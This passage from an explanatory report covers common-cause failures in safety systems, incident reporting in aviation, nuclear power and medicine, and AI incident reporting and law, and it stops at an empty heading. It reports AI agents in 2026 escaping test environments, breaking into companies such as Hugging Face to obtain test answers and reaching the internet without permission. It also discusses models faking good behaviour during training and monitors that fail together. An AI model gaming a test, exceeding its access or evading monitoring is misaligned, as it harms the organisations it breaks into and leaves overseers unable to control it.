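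| Major: much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

To satisfy the rule, a manufacturer must calculate a probability and also show that no single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA counts several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, because even a few shared causes can make joint failure much more likely. In the earlier example of an aircraft with two engines, a beta factor of 5%, meaning that 5% of each engine's failures had a shared cause, would make both engines fail on about one flight in 200,000 instead of one in 100 million.

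In July 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 airliner broke apart over Iowa. Any one of the aircraft's three hydraulic systems was enough to control the plane, but their lines ran close together in the tail, and flying metal from the engine disabled all three. The pilots steered with the two remaining engines, but more than a third of the 296 people aboard died in the crash landing.

The rule also depends on someone correctly judging how severe a failure would be. Boeing rated a malfunction of a flight-control program on its 737 MAX as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would quickly correct it, and it let the program act on data from a single sensor. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Congress later told the FAA to make manufacturers document such failures and the time pilots need to respond, and the 2024 guidance implements that instruction.

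### Fukushima: one flood, many safeguards

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the coast of Japan. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, the three reactors that were running shut down automatically. The earthquake cut off the outside power supply, and the emergency diesel generators started as planned.

Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 13 metres high reached the plant, where the ground around Units 1 to 4 was only 10 metres above the reference level. According to the *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012) by TEPCO, the plant's operator, the water flooded many of the power panels and stopped the generators everywhere except at Unit 6. Two air-cooled generators at Units 2 and 4 stayed dry but could not deliver power because the flood had reached their switchboards. Units 1 and 2 also lost battery power. The batteries at Unit 3 survived the flood but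 later ran down, and the fuel in all three reactors melted.

The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) points out that a flood can disable every component that is not waterproof, no matter how many spares there are or how much they differ. The plant had a warning in 1991, when seawater from a corroded pipe flooded a generator room at Unit 1. The IAEA estimates from that event that floods capable of disabling the generators, batteries and switchboards would happen at least once in 1,000 years of running a reactor.

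A safety review of November 2010 had estimated the chance of core damage at Unit 1 as 3.9 in 100 million per year, or about once in 26 million years. The estimate covered equipment failures inside the plant but left out fires, floods, earthquakes and tsunamis. It also assumed that outside power had a 95% chance of returning within half an hour and that a reactor could draw power from a neighbouring one. An earthquake and a tsunami could make both assumptions wrong at the same time.

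TEPCO did consider larger waves. In 2008 a trial calculation based on a stronger earthquake gave a height of up to 15.7 metres. TEPCO reports that its managers judged their existing method to be cautious already, so they kept it and asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question. In 2009 the company used the old method and estimated a height of 6.1 metres.

At Unit 1, one safeguard also worked against another. The reactor had a cooling system that needed no pumps. Engineers had designed its valves to close if their control circuits lost power, because the circuits could then no longer detect a burst pipe, and closed valves would keep radioactive steam inside. In March 2011 the power failed and the valves closed, but the reactor needed cooling more than protection against a leak. The operators did not notice that the system was shut off, and emergency staff believed it was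 still running, which delayed their attempts to restore cooling.

### Can organisations manage such systems?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow had described accidents of this kind in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by Three Mile Island. He called a system complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not intend and operators cannot easily see. He called it tightly coupled if one event leads to the next so quickly, and with so little slack, that people have no time to step in. A university is complex, but people usually have time to correct its mistakes, while a dam is tightly coupled but works in a fairly simple way.

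Perrow argued that a complex, tightly coupled system will eventually have an accident in which small failures combine in an unforeseen way, however well people run it. He thought no organisation could both let staff on the spot improvise, as complexity requires, and impose the central control and strict drill that tight coupling requires. He wanted societies to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

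At the University of California, Berkeley, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied organisations that had far fewer accidents than expected for such work, including American air traffic control and two Navy aircraft carriers. On the carriers they found an answer to Perrow's dilemma. Officers gave orders by rank in quiet periods, but during busy flight operations decisions moved to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Crews also rewarded people who admitted errors. When a sailor on the *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in, the planes in the air went to bases on land until the crew found it. The sailor received a commendation the next day.

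These studies show how people can run a dangerous system well for years. They cannot show that these organisations would avoid a very rare disaster, because the researchers chose them for their good records and observed them for only a few years. Carrier crews also repeat the same operations thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly, an advantage that operators of an immature technology lack. Leveson and two colleagues objected that air traffic control is not tightly coupled, since controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time for correcting mistakes.

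Perrow's evidence has the opposite bias. He worked mainly from accidents, which can easily look inevitable in hindsight. His theory also doesn't predict how often accidents will happen, so a long period without one cannot refute it.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the records of American nuclear forces. This was a hard test for Perrow's view, because the forces had money, discipline and every reason to prevent an accidental nuclear war, which had never happened. Sagan still found a long series of near misses.

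During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. This triggered alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

The bomber that crashed near Thule in 1968 was a safeguard. Its crew monitored the base's early-warning radar so that commanders could find out whether the base was under attack if they lost contact with it. If the aircraft had hit the base and one of its bombs had exploded, commanders would have lost contact and detected a nuclear explosion at the same moment, as they would in a Soviet attack.

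Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. His cases show that safeguards failed together, and sometimes caused the danger, even in a very careful organisation. They do not show how close any event came to war, because people stopped each one before it reached the remaining safeguards. Someone who believes organisations can be made reliable could count the officer at Volk Field as a success. By 1993 the United States had faced another nuclear power for 44 years without an accidental war, but by the rule of three that record excludes only a risk above about 7% a year.

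The two schools disagree less than their conclusions suggest. La Porte and his colleagues did not claim that any organisation could avoid accidents forever. A navy can lose an aircraft and keep operating, but Perrow worried most about systems in which a single accident could be catastrophic.

### Safeguards that add risk

An extra safeguard can cause the accident it is meant to prevent. Late in the construction of Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit, engineers added zirconium plates at the bottom of the vessel as a safety measure. In October 1966 a plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted.

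In the earlier example with three safeguards and a beta factor of 5%, a fourth of the same kind would prevent only about one accident in 12 million years. If the new device caused accidents more often than that, the plant would be safer without it. Nobody could establish such a low rate by testing, so engineers need a better reason to add a device than the general idea that more protection is safer.

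Safeguards can also change how people behave. Sagan warned that workers may leave a problem to someone else when several people share responsibility for it, and that managers may use an added margin of safety to run a system faster. Suppose one careful inspector finds 90% of defects. Two equally careful inspectors who work independently together miss 1%. But if each relies on the other and finds only 68%, together they miss about 10%, as many as one careful inspector alone.

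Low calculated risks can have a similar effect on a whole industry. The IAEA found that the results of limited risk studies had contributed to confidence about safety at Fukushima. Its head, Yukiya Amano, concluded that Japan was unprepared for the accident because it had considered its nuclear plants safe (World Nuclear News, *Complacency contributed to Fukushima accident, says Amano*, 2015).

### Independence in an immature technology

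Engineers find most shared causes by studying failures. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues note in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (2022) that most models of common-cause failure rely on operating data. A new technology has little such data, and its builders do not yet know which features of their safeguards matter.

By the rule of three, an evaluator would have to examine about 60 of a safeguard's failures, and find no shared cause in any of them, to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of its failures are shared. If the safeguard fails once in 100 demands, that takes about 6,000 demands. After ten failures without a shared cause, the true share could still be as high as 26%.

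Using different designs helps less than engineers might expect. The IAEA's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) warns that different machines may contain identical parts. Software written by separate teams can also have related faults. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran each through a million tests. The programs rarely failed, but two or more failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Different programmers had made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem.

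AI developers face this difficulty when they combine ways of making a model safe. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together one time in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add no protection.

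The two researchers then compare seven real techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. They find that three techniques that are cheap to add to current training methods share almost all their weaknesses:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses another model's ratings, guided by written principles.
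- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a more capable model under the supervision of a weaker one.

All three depend on an answer being easier to judge than to produce, and a model that learned early in training to fake good behaviour might defeat them all. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining two techniques with different weaknesses, debate and representation engineering. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. But with either technique, a model might still apply what it learned dangerously in new situations. Nobody has shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

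Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on judgement rather than measured failures. Two techniques can be vulnerable to the same condition and still fail on different occasions, so we can't infer the size of the beta factor from a shared weakness. Dung and Mai also leave out safeguards that act after training, such as monitoring, and these may be more independent.

Different kinds of monitoring can also fail for the same reason. Suppose a company trains an AI agent to refuse harmful tasks, has a second model review the agent's actions and runs a program that searches the logs for signs of trouble. If the reviewer is a copy of the agent, the same document may mislead both. If the reviewer and the search program read the same logs, neither will detect an action that the logs leave out. The company can use a reviewer from another developer, record actions where the agent cannot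 alter them and limit the agent's permissions in ways that do not depend on any model's judgement. Models from different developers may still share weaknesses, because they are trained on much of the same text.

Testers can measure part of this dependence by checking how often one safeguard misses the harmful actions that another missed. Suppose the agent's training fails to prevent 1% of the harmful actions in a test, and the reviewer misses 1% of harmful actions overall. If the two safeguards were independent, one harmful action in 10,000 would get past both. But if the reviewer misses 30% of the actions that the training failed to prevent, 30 in 10,000 would. Such a test covers only the kinds of harmful action that the testers thought to include.

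## Reporting and investigating incidents in aviation, nuclear power and medicine

Daily use brings out failures that tests missed, often first as near misses, and usually only one of many operators sees each of them. Incident reporting is a way to tell the rest, so that they can correct the fault without having the accident themselves. It takes seven steps:

1. Somebody notices that something went wrong.
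2. They report it.
3. The people who receive the report remove the names.
4. Analysts work out what happened and look for similar cases.
5. They warn everyone who might face the same danger.
6. Somebody with the authority to do so changes the equipment, the procedure or the training.
7. Somebody checks that the change worked.

A near miss leads to a lasting fix only if all seven steps work, whereas safeguards in series prevent an accident if any one of them works. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, a single near miss has about a 21% chance (0.8^7) of leading to a fix. With ten near misses from the same cause, the chance that at least one leads to a fix rises to about 90%. But extra near misses don't help if all the reports go to one office and nobody there acts on them.

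### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974 a Trans World Airlines (TWA) Boeing 727 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the flight in its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975). The controller cleared the crew for the approach while they were still 44 nautical miles from the airport. They took this as permission to descend immediately to 1,800 feet, an altitude that was safe only much closer to the airport. The captain noticed a minimum of 3,400 feet on his chart but decided that the clearance overrode it. The aircraft hit a mountain about 25 nautical miles from Dulles, and all 92 people aboard died.

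Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. The pilots realised this only after landing, and told United through a new programme that let them report anonymously and without punishment. United spoke to the Dulles tower and understood that controllers would in future give this clearance closer to the airport and watch the flights on radar. The airline also showed the chart to several of its pilots, who all read it correctly, so it made no recommendation to the FAA. It reminded its own crews that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them responsible for their altitude, but no system existed for sending such a warning to TWA's pilots.

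Accounts differ on how much the FAA's leaders knew. NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) says the FAA learned of the incident. *Secret is safe*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, reports that the agency said it did not know what to do with the information. The NTSB found that the FAA had no formal way for pilots or controllers to report unsafe procedures of this kind, and witnesses told the board that people kept quiet for fear of punishment.

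The US Air Force and TWA itself had already told the FAA that pilots could misunderstand the phrase "cleared for the approach". A better reporting system would have spread United's warning, but somebody would still have had to change the phrase or the procedure.

### Why NASA receives the reports

The FAA set up its own reporting programme in May 1975 and promised not to punish most people who used it. Pilots were wary, because the FAA can suspend their licences. Reynard explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that the agency therefore turned to NASA, which does research on aviation but has no power to punish anyone. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on 15 April 1976, with money from the FAA.

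William Reynard, who directed the system from 1980 to 1996, distinguished two protections for people who report. Under use immunity, the FAA may not use the report against them. Under transactional immunity, it also waives the penalty if it learns of the violation in some other way. Reynard thought a reporting system might succeed without transactional immunity but not without use immunity.

The waiver has limits. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still record a violation, but it imposes no fine or suspension if all of these conditions hold:

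- The violation was not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the day they should have become aware of it.

NASA removes names from ordinary reports, but it passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. Otherwise a smuggler, or a pilot who had caused a crash, could gain protection by filing a report. The FAA tightened the original waiver in 1979. Reynard believed that keeping the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting programme. The FAA says that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

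### From report to warning

Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Many are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, and they may telephone the reporter for details. They then cut off the part of the form with the reporter's name, send it back as proof of filing, and remove anything else that could identify the people involved. After the analysis they destroy the original report. The public database replaces the names of real airports with "ZZZ".

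If a report describes a serious hazard, the analysts alert whoever can correct it, though NASA cannot order a correction. In 2023, for example, they warned the FAA that one chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for a holding pattern, a loop that aircraft fly while they wait. The FAA confirmed the error and promised corrected charts by October.

According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month at first, now generally receives more than 10,000, and has had over 2.3 million in all. NASA counted roughly one alert for every 140 reports in *ASRS*, a paper from about 2002, but there was only about one for every 600 from 2014 to 2023. This may be because more of the reports concern hazards that the FAA already knows about, or because the analysts have too little time. InvestigateWest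 found some years ago that a team of about ten part-time experts reviewed every report but fully processed only 20% of them.

### The Washington collision of 2025

On 29 January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB then found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 on which airliners and helicopters had come close to each other near that airport. Michigan Public's *NTSB blames deep systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026) reports that more than 80 of these were serious close calls. According to FlightGlobal, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told reporters that the data came from a voluntary reporting system the FAA could have consulted at any time.

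According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the FAA had neither analysed the data sufficiently nor acted on warnings from local controllers. At its hearing, the board also heard testimony that staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports that made their facility look bad (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*).

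People had noticed and recorded the danger thousands of times. The process failed at the fourth and sixth steps, both inside a single agency, so more reports would probably not have helped. After the collision, the board made 33 recommendations to the FAA. By September 2026 it had judged the agency's response to 11 of them unacceptable, according to *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* (Shepardson, 2026).

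### Investigation without blame

When an aviation accident happens, investigators follow Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the annex. Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and investigators do not assign blame or legal liability.

The country where an aircraft accident happens leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built may each send a representative, who can bring experts from the airline or the manufacturer. Investigators send a preliminary report within 30 days and should publish the final one within a year if they can. They may recommend changes at any point, and an authority that receives a recommendation has 90 days to say what it will do about it.

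Courts and police may hold their own inquiries, but these must stay separate from the safety investigation. Countries also have to protect witness statements and cockpit recordings from other uses, because a pilot who expects a prosecutor to read their statement has good reason to leave out mistakes. An authority can allow disclosure if it decides that disclosure matters more than the harm it would do to future investigations.

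Blame can also end an inquiry too early, because investigators who have found a careless pilot may stop asking why a careful one could have made the same error. After the TWA crash, some NTSB members dissented from the board's finding on the cause. The board could still send the FAA 14 recommendations, because clearer instructions and charts would help no matter who had been most at fault.

Investigators also need to be independent of the regulator, because they often have to criticise it, as the NTSB did in 1975 and again in 2026. The drawback is that the NTSB can only recommend changes.

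Practice often falls short of the rules. After the Concorde crash of 2000, a French court convicted Continental Airlines and one of its mechanics of manslaughter, though an appeal court overturned the convictions in 2012. Some countries take years to publish a final report, or never publish one. The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) calls for timely and transparent investigations that meet ICAO's standards.

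### How much safer reporting has made flying

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, in a study published in 2024, estimated the risk of death for airline passengers around the world.

| Period | Passenger boardings for each death |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of almost 40, but nobody can say how much of the fall is due to reporting. The decline did not speed up noticeably after 1976, and many countries had no system like NASA's until much later. Engines, training, radar and weather forecasts improved in the same decades. After the TWA crash, the Flight Safety Foundation notes, the FAA set up incident reporting and, at about the same time, ordered airlines to install devices that warn pilots when they fly too close to the ground. A later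 fall in crashes into mountains could be due to either measure.

Reporting also leads to other safety improvements, which makes its own effect even harder to isolate. NASA says its reports helped bring about the 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation at critical stages of flight, and contributed to collision warning systems and teamwork training. Such examples are good evidence that reporting has made flying safer, but they do not show how many lives it has saved, and NASA calls the number of accidents prevented unknowable.

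### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The valve was on top of the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure. As steam escaped, the water level in the tank rose even though the reactor was losing water. The operators had learned in training never to let the tank fill up, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Fortunately, the reactor was running at only about 9% of full power, and they found the open valve in about 20 minutes.

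Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, saw how dangerous the operators' reaction could have been. In February 1978 he urged the company to tell its customers not to cut emergency cooling in this way. Colleagues in another department worried that his instructions might cause a different problem. Nobody settled the question, and the company sent no new instructions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, also investigated the event but did not alert other plants to the operators' mistake.

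On 28 March 1979, thirteen months after Dunn's memo, the same kind of valve stuck open in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. This reactor was running near full power. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators saw the water level rise and cut back the emergency cooling, as the operators in Ohio had done. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted.

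Nobody had a clear duty to warn other airlines before TWA 514 crashed. Babcock & Wilcox did have a duty to warn its customers, and it had a list of them. One of its engineers had already drafted the warning, but it was held up by a technical objection that no manager had a deadline to resolve.

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later in 1979. Its staff study events at every plant and send out warnings, the most serious of which list actions that plants are expected to take. Roughly every two years, a team that includes employees of other utilities visits each plant and checks, among other things, whether it has taken them. INPO therefore follows up on its warnings, which NASA has no authority to do. Utilities accept this scrutiny partly because a bad accident at one company could turn the public against all of them. INPO keeps its ratings of plants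 confidential, which makes frank criticism easier but prevents outsiders from judging how well the system works.

In 1980 the typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules in that period. The NRC also considered copying NASA's reporting system for pilots. The Aerospace Corporation studied that system for the NRC and found it successful, fairly cheap and broadly acceptable to people in aviation.

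A warning can reach a plant without preventing the problem it describes. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a thin inner lining held back the pressurised water. The industry had known about this kind of corrosion for years, and in 2001 the NRC had asked plants to look for the cracks that let the acid out.

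### Hospitals: many reports and little analysis

Hospitals also repeated a known mistake, as happened with TWA 514. The cancer drug vincristine is given into a vein and is almost always fatal if injected into the spine. In 2000 a British government report, *An Organisation with a Memory*, counted at least 13 patients who had died or been paralysed since 1985 because of drugs wrongly injected into the spine. In January 2001 doctors in Nottingham injected vincristine into the spine of an 18-year-old, Wayne Jowett, and he died.

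Partly in response to that report, the National Health Service set up a national reporting system in 2003. By around 2019, staff in England were submitting about 2 million reports a year, roughly 20 times as many as NASA receives. Spending just ten minutes reading each one would take about 200 full-time analysts. The national team's clinicians concentrated on reports of death or severe harm, so they examined few near misses individually.

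Even so, most events never enter such systems. In a 2007 study, Ali Baba-Akbari Sari and colleagues checked the records of about 1,000 admissions to an English hospital and found that safety incidents had harmed 110 patients. The hospital's reporting system had picked up only six of these cases. In 2012 inspectors at the American health department estimated that hospital staff had reported about 14% of the events that harmed patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Staff often did not think the harm needed reporting, for instance because they saw it as a common side effect of treatment.

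Carl Macrae, who had studied airline safety, argued in 2016 that hospitals had misunderstood what made reporting useful in aviation. They had concentrated on collecting as many reports as possible, whereas airlines used a report mainly as a reason to investigate. Hospitals also face a harder task, because treatments vary far more than flights do, and sick patients often get worse without any mistake, so an error is less obvious than an aircraft at the wrong altitude.

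Medicine has done better where a few people studied a narrow problem closely. In 1978 Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer at Massachusetts General Hospital, and his colleagues analysed 359 preventable incidents that anaesthetists and other staff had described in interviews. Disconnected breathing tubes were a frequent problem. Harvard's hospitals adopted standards for monitoring anaesthetised patients in the mid-1980s, and other hospitals followed. Britain's health service also found a better remedy for the vincristine error than reminding staff again to be careful. In 2008 it told hospitals to give the drug to adults and teenagers from small drip bags, which are hard to mistake for a spinal injection.

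### Why the number of reports does not measure safety

The number of reports depends on two things:

reports = events × share of events that people report

If events fall by 20% while the share that people report doubles, the number of reports rises by 60%. Reports to NASA have grown about 25-fold since 1976, but flying has not become 25 times as dangerous.

People in aviation recognise that the number of reports depends partly on how willing people are to file them. NASA described a surge in reports in 2023 as a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. When reports to a programme for business aviation fell in 2025, its organisers warned that employees might have stopped sending them in, according to AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip, Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025). In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher,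 found that hospital nursing teams with better leadership and teamwork had more recorded medication errors, apparently because their nurses felt free to admit them.

A manager who rewards a low number of incident reports will get fewer reports, and perhaps more accidents. Reports are also a biased sample, because people who have broken a rule have a reason to report that others lack. NASA does not verify the reports it receives.

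In the early 2000s, NASA interviewed thousands of randomly chosen pilots to get a fairer sample. But the National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) found too many flaws in the survey to recommend using its published data for trends. The assessment treats the fatal accident rate as the most important measure of safety, but that rate is hard to interpret over short periods because there are so few fatal accidents. Airlines had only eight in 2025 (InTravel Report, 2026). Flight recorders help because they capture events whether or not anyone reports them.

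### The ratio of near misses to accidents

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers have drawn these ratios as a pyramid ever since. Many concluded that reducing the small events at the bottom would reduce the serious accidents at the top in proportion.

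There is no fixed ratio of near misses to accidents. Heinrich's original records are lost, so nobody can check his figures. In 1969 Frank Bird studied a much larger set of industrial accidents and found 600 near misses for each serious injury. The ratio also depends on what counts as a near miss. The 15,214 events near Reagan National were those where an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. At 300 near misses per accident, there would have been about 50 collisions. Only 85 of the events were closer than 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, and at the same ratio those would have produced less than a third of a collision.

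The ratio of near misses to deaths also differs from one danger to another. Suppose a factory has 3,000 near misses a year from slips and falls and 10 from its chemical process, and each danger causes one death a year. If managers prevent nine tenths of the slips and falls, total near misses drop by about 90%, but deaths drop by only 45%, from 2 to 1.1 a year. Managers at BP's Texas City refinery had taken a falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that the process was safe too, before an explosion there killed 15 workers in March 2005.

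Engineers can weight near misses by how likely each was to become an accident, instead of just counting them. For serious events at American reactors, the NRC estimates the chance that the event would have damaged the core, given what had already failed. Its estimate for the corroded lid at Davis-Besse was about 0.6%. By this measure, the lid counts six times as much as a thousand events that each had a one in a million chance of damaging a core. The method requires a model of how one failure leads to the next, which the builders of an immature technology seldom have.

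## Reporting incidents with AI systems

Anyone in American aviation can report a danger to NASA, but people who build or use AI have no equivalent office. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) found no widely adopted system for recording near misses with AI, and most laws that require reports cover only harm that has already happened. It became clear how little these laws cover in 2026, when AI agents from several developers broke into other organisations' computers.

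### How AI incidents come to light

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others to download, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the agents responsible were its own. It had been testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. The agents left the closed test environment and went to Hugging Face's systems for the answers to the test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls the break-in the first known autonomous cyber incident involving systems that the public could not yet use.

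OpenAI had missed earlier warnings, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026), which describes the company's technical report. On 27 June a security monitor raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to the agents but decided that the test could continue. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents access the internet without permission. OpenAI wrote that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier. As with the helicopters near Reagan National Airport, people had recorded the danger beforehand, but nobody with the authority to remove it did so.

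More cases followed. Anthropic said that its models had hacked three companies during security tests, and Meta reported a similar case. Outside researchers found further incidents that they linked to OpenAI's agents, according to Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*

Two AI companies were late to disclose incidents involving their systems. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

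The public has learned of incidents with AI systems from developers, breached companies, independent researchers and government evaluators, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara of the research organisation GovAI. The brief treats this as a sign of gaps in the laws that require reports.

Developers' automated monitors miss many problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Some harm is also invisible to any one company because its signs are scattered among the developer, the cloud provider and the firms that build products on the model.

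### What the laws require

The definition of an incident determines which events a regulator hears about. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident as an event that caused or could have caused harm, which includes near misses. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts an event as an incident only if it caused harm, and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a hazard.

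The European Union's AI Act requires reports only of a "serious incident", in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

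- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and it must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

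New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition as California but set a shorter deadline.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Are near misses included? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | No | Little practical effect until the rules on high-risk systems apply |
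| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay | Not under the Act's definition | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier AI developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only some cases of deception by a model | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier AI developers | 72 hours | As in California | Takes effect in January 2027 |
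| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier AI developers | 72 hours | As in California | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The European Commission's *Article 73*, the official text, sets out the most detailed procedure. Its deadlines run from the day the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Until it has told the authorities, it may not change the system in ways that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

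It is doubtful whether anyone has to follow this procedure yet. High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as employment, policing and medical devices. In July 2026 the EU postponed most obligations for them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the delay applies only to Chapter III of the Act, and the reporting duty is in Chapter IX, under Article 73. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* indicates that the postponed sections include the rules on which systems count as high-risk. The reporting duty therefore formally applies, but to a category of systems that has no legal effect yet.

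Article 55 of the EU AI Act matters more for frontier AI. It has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. Makers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", a large-scale risk arising from the models' high capabilities, must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, which supervises such models for the European Commission. The July 2026 amendments also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Providers of these systems will send their serious-incident reports to the AI Office too, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A company that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

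The United States has no general federal duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by an AI model. Merken and Scarcella explain that older laws cover some cases. Companies listed on a stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. But a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone if there is no data breach and no effect on investors or consumers.

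*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. Fewer than 30% of them, so at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

### Applying the laws to the events of 2026

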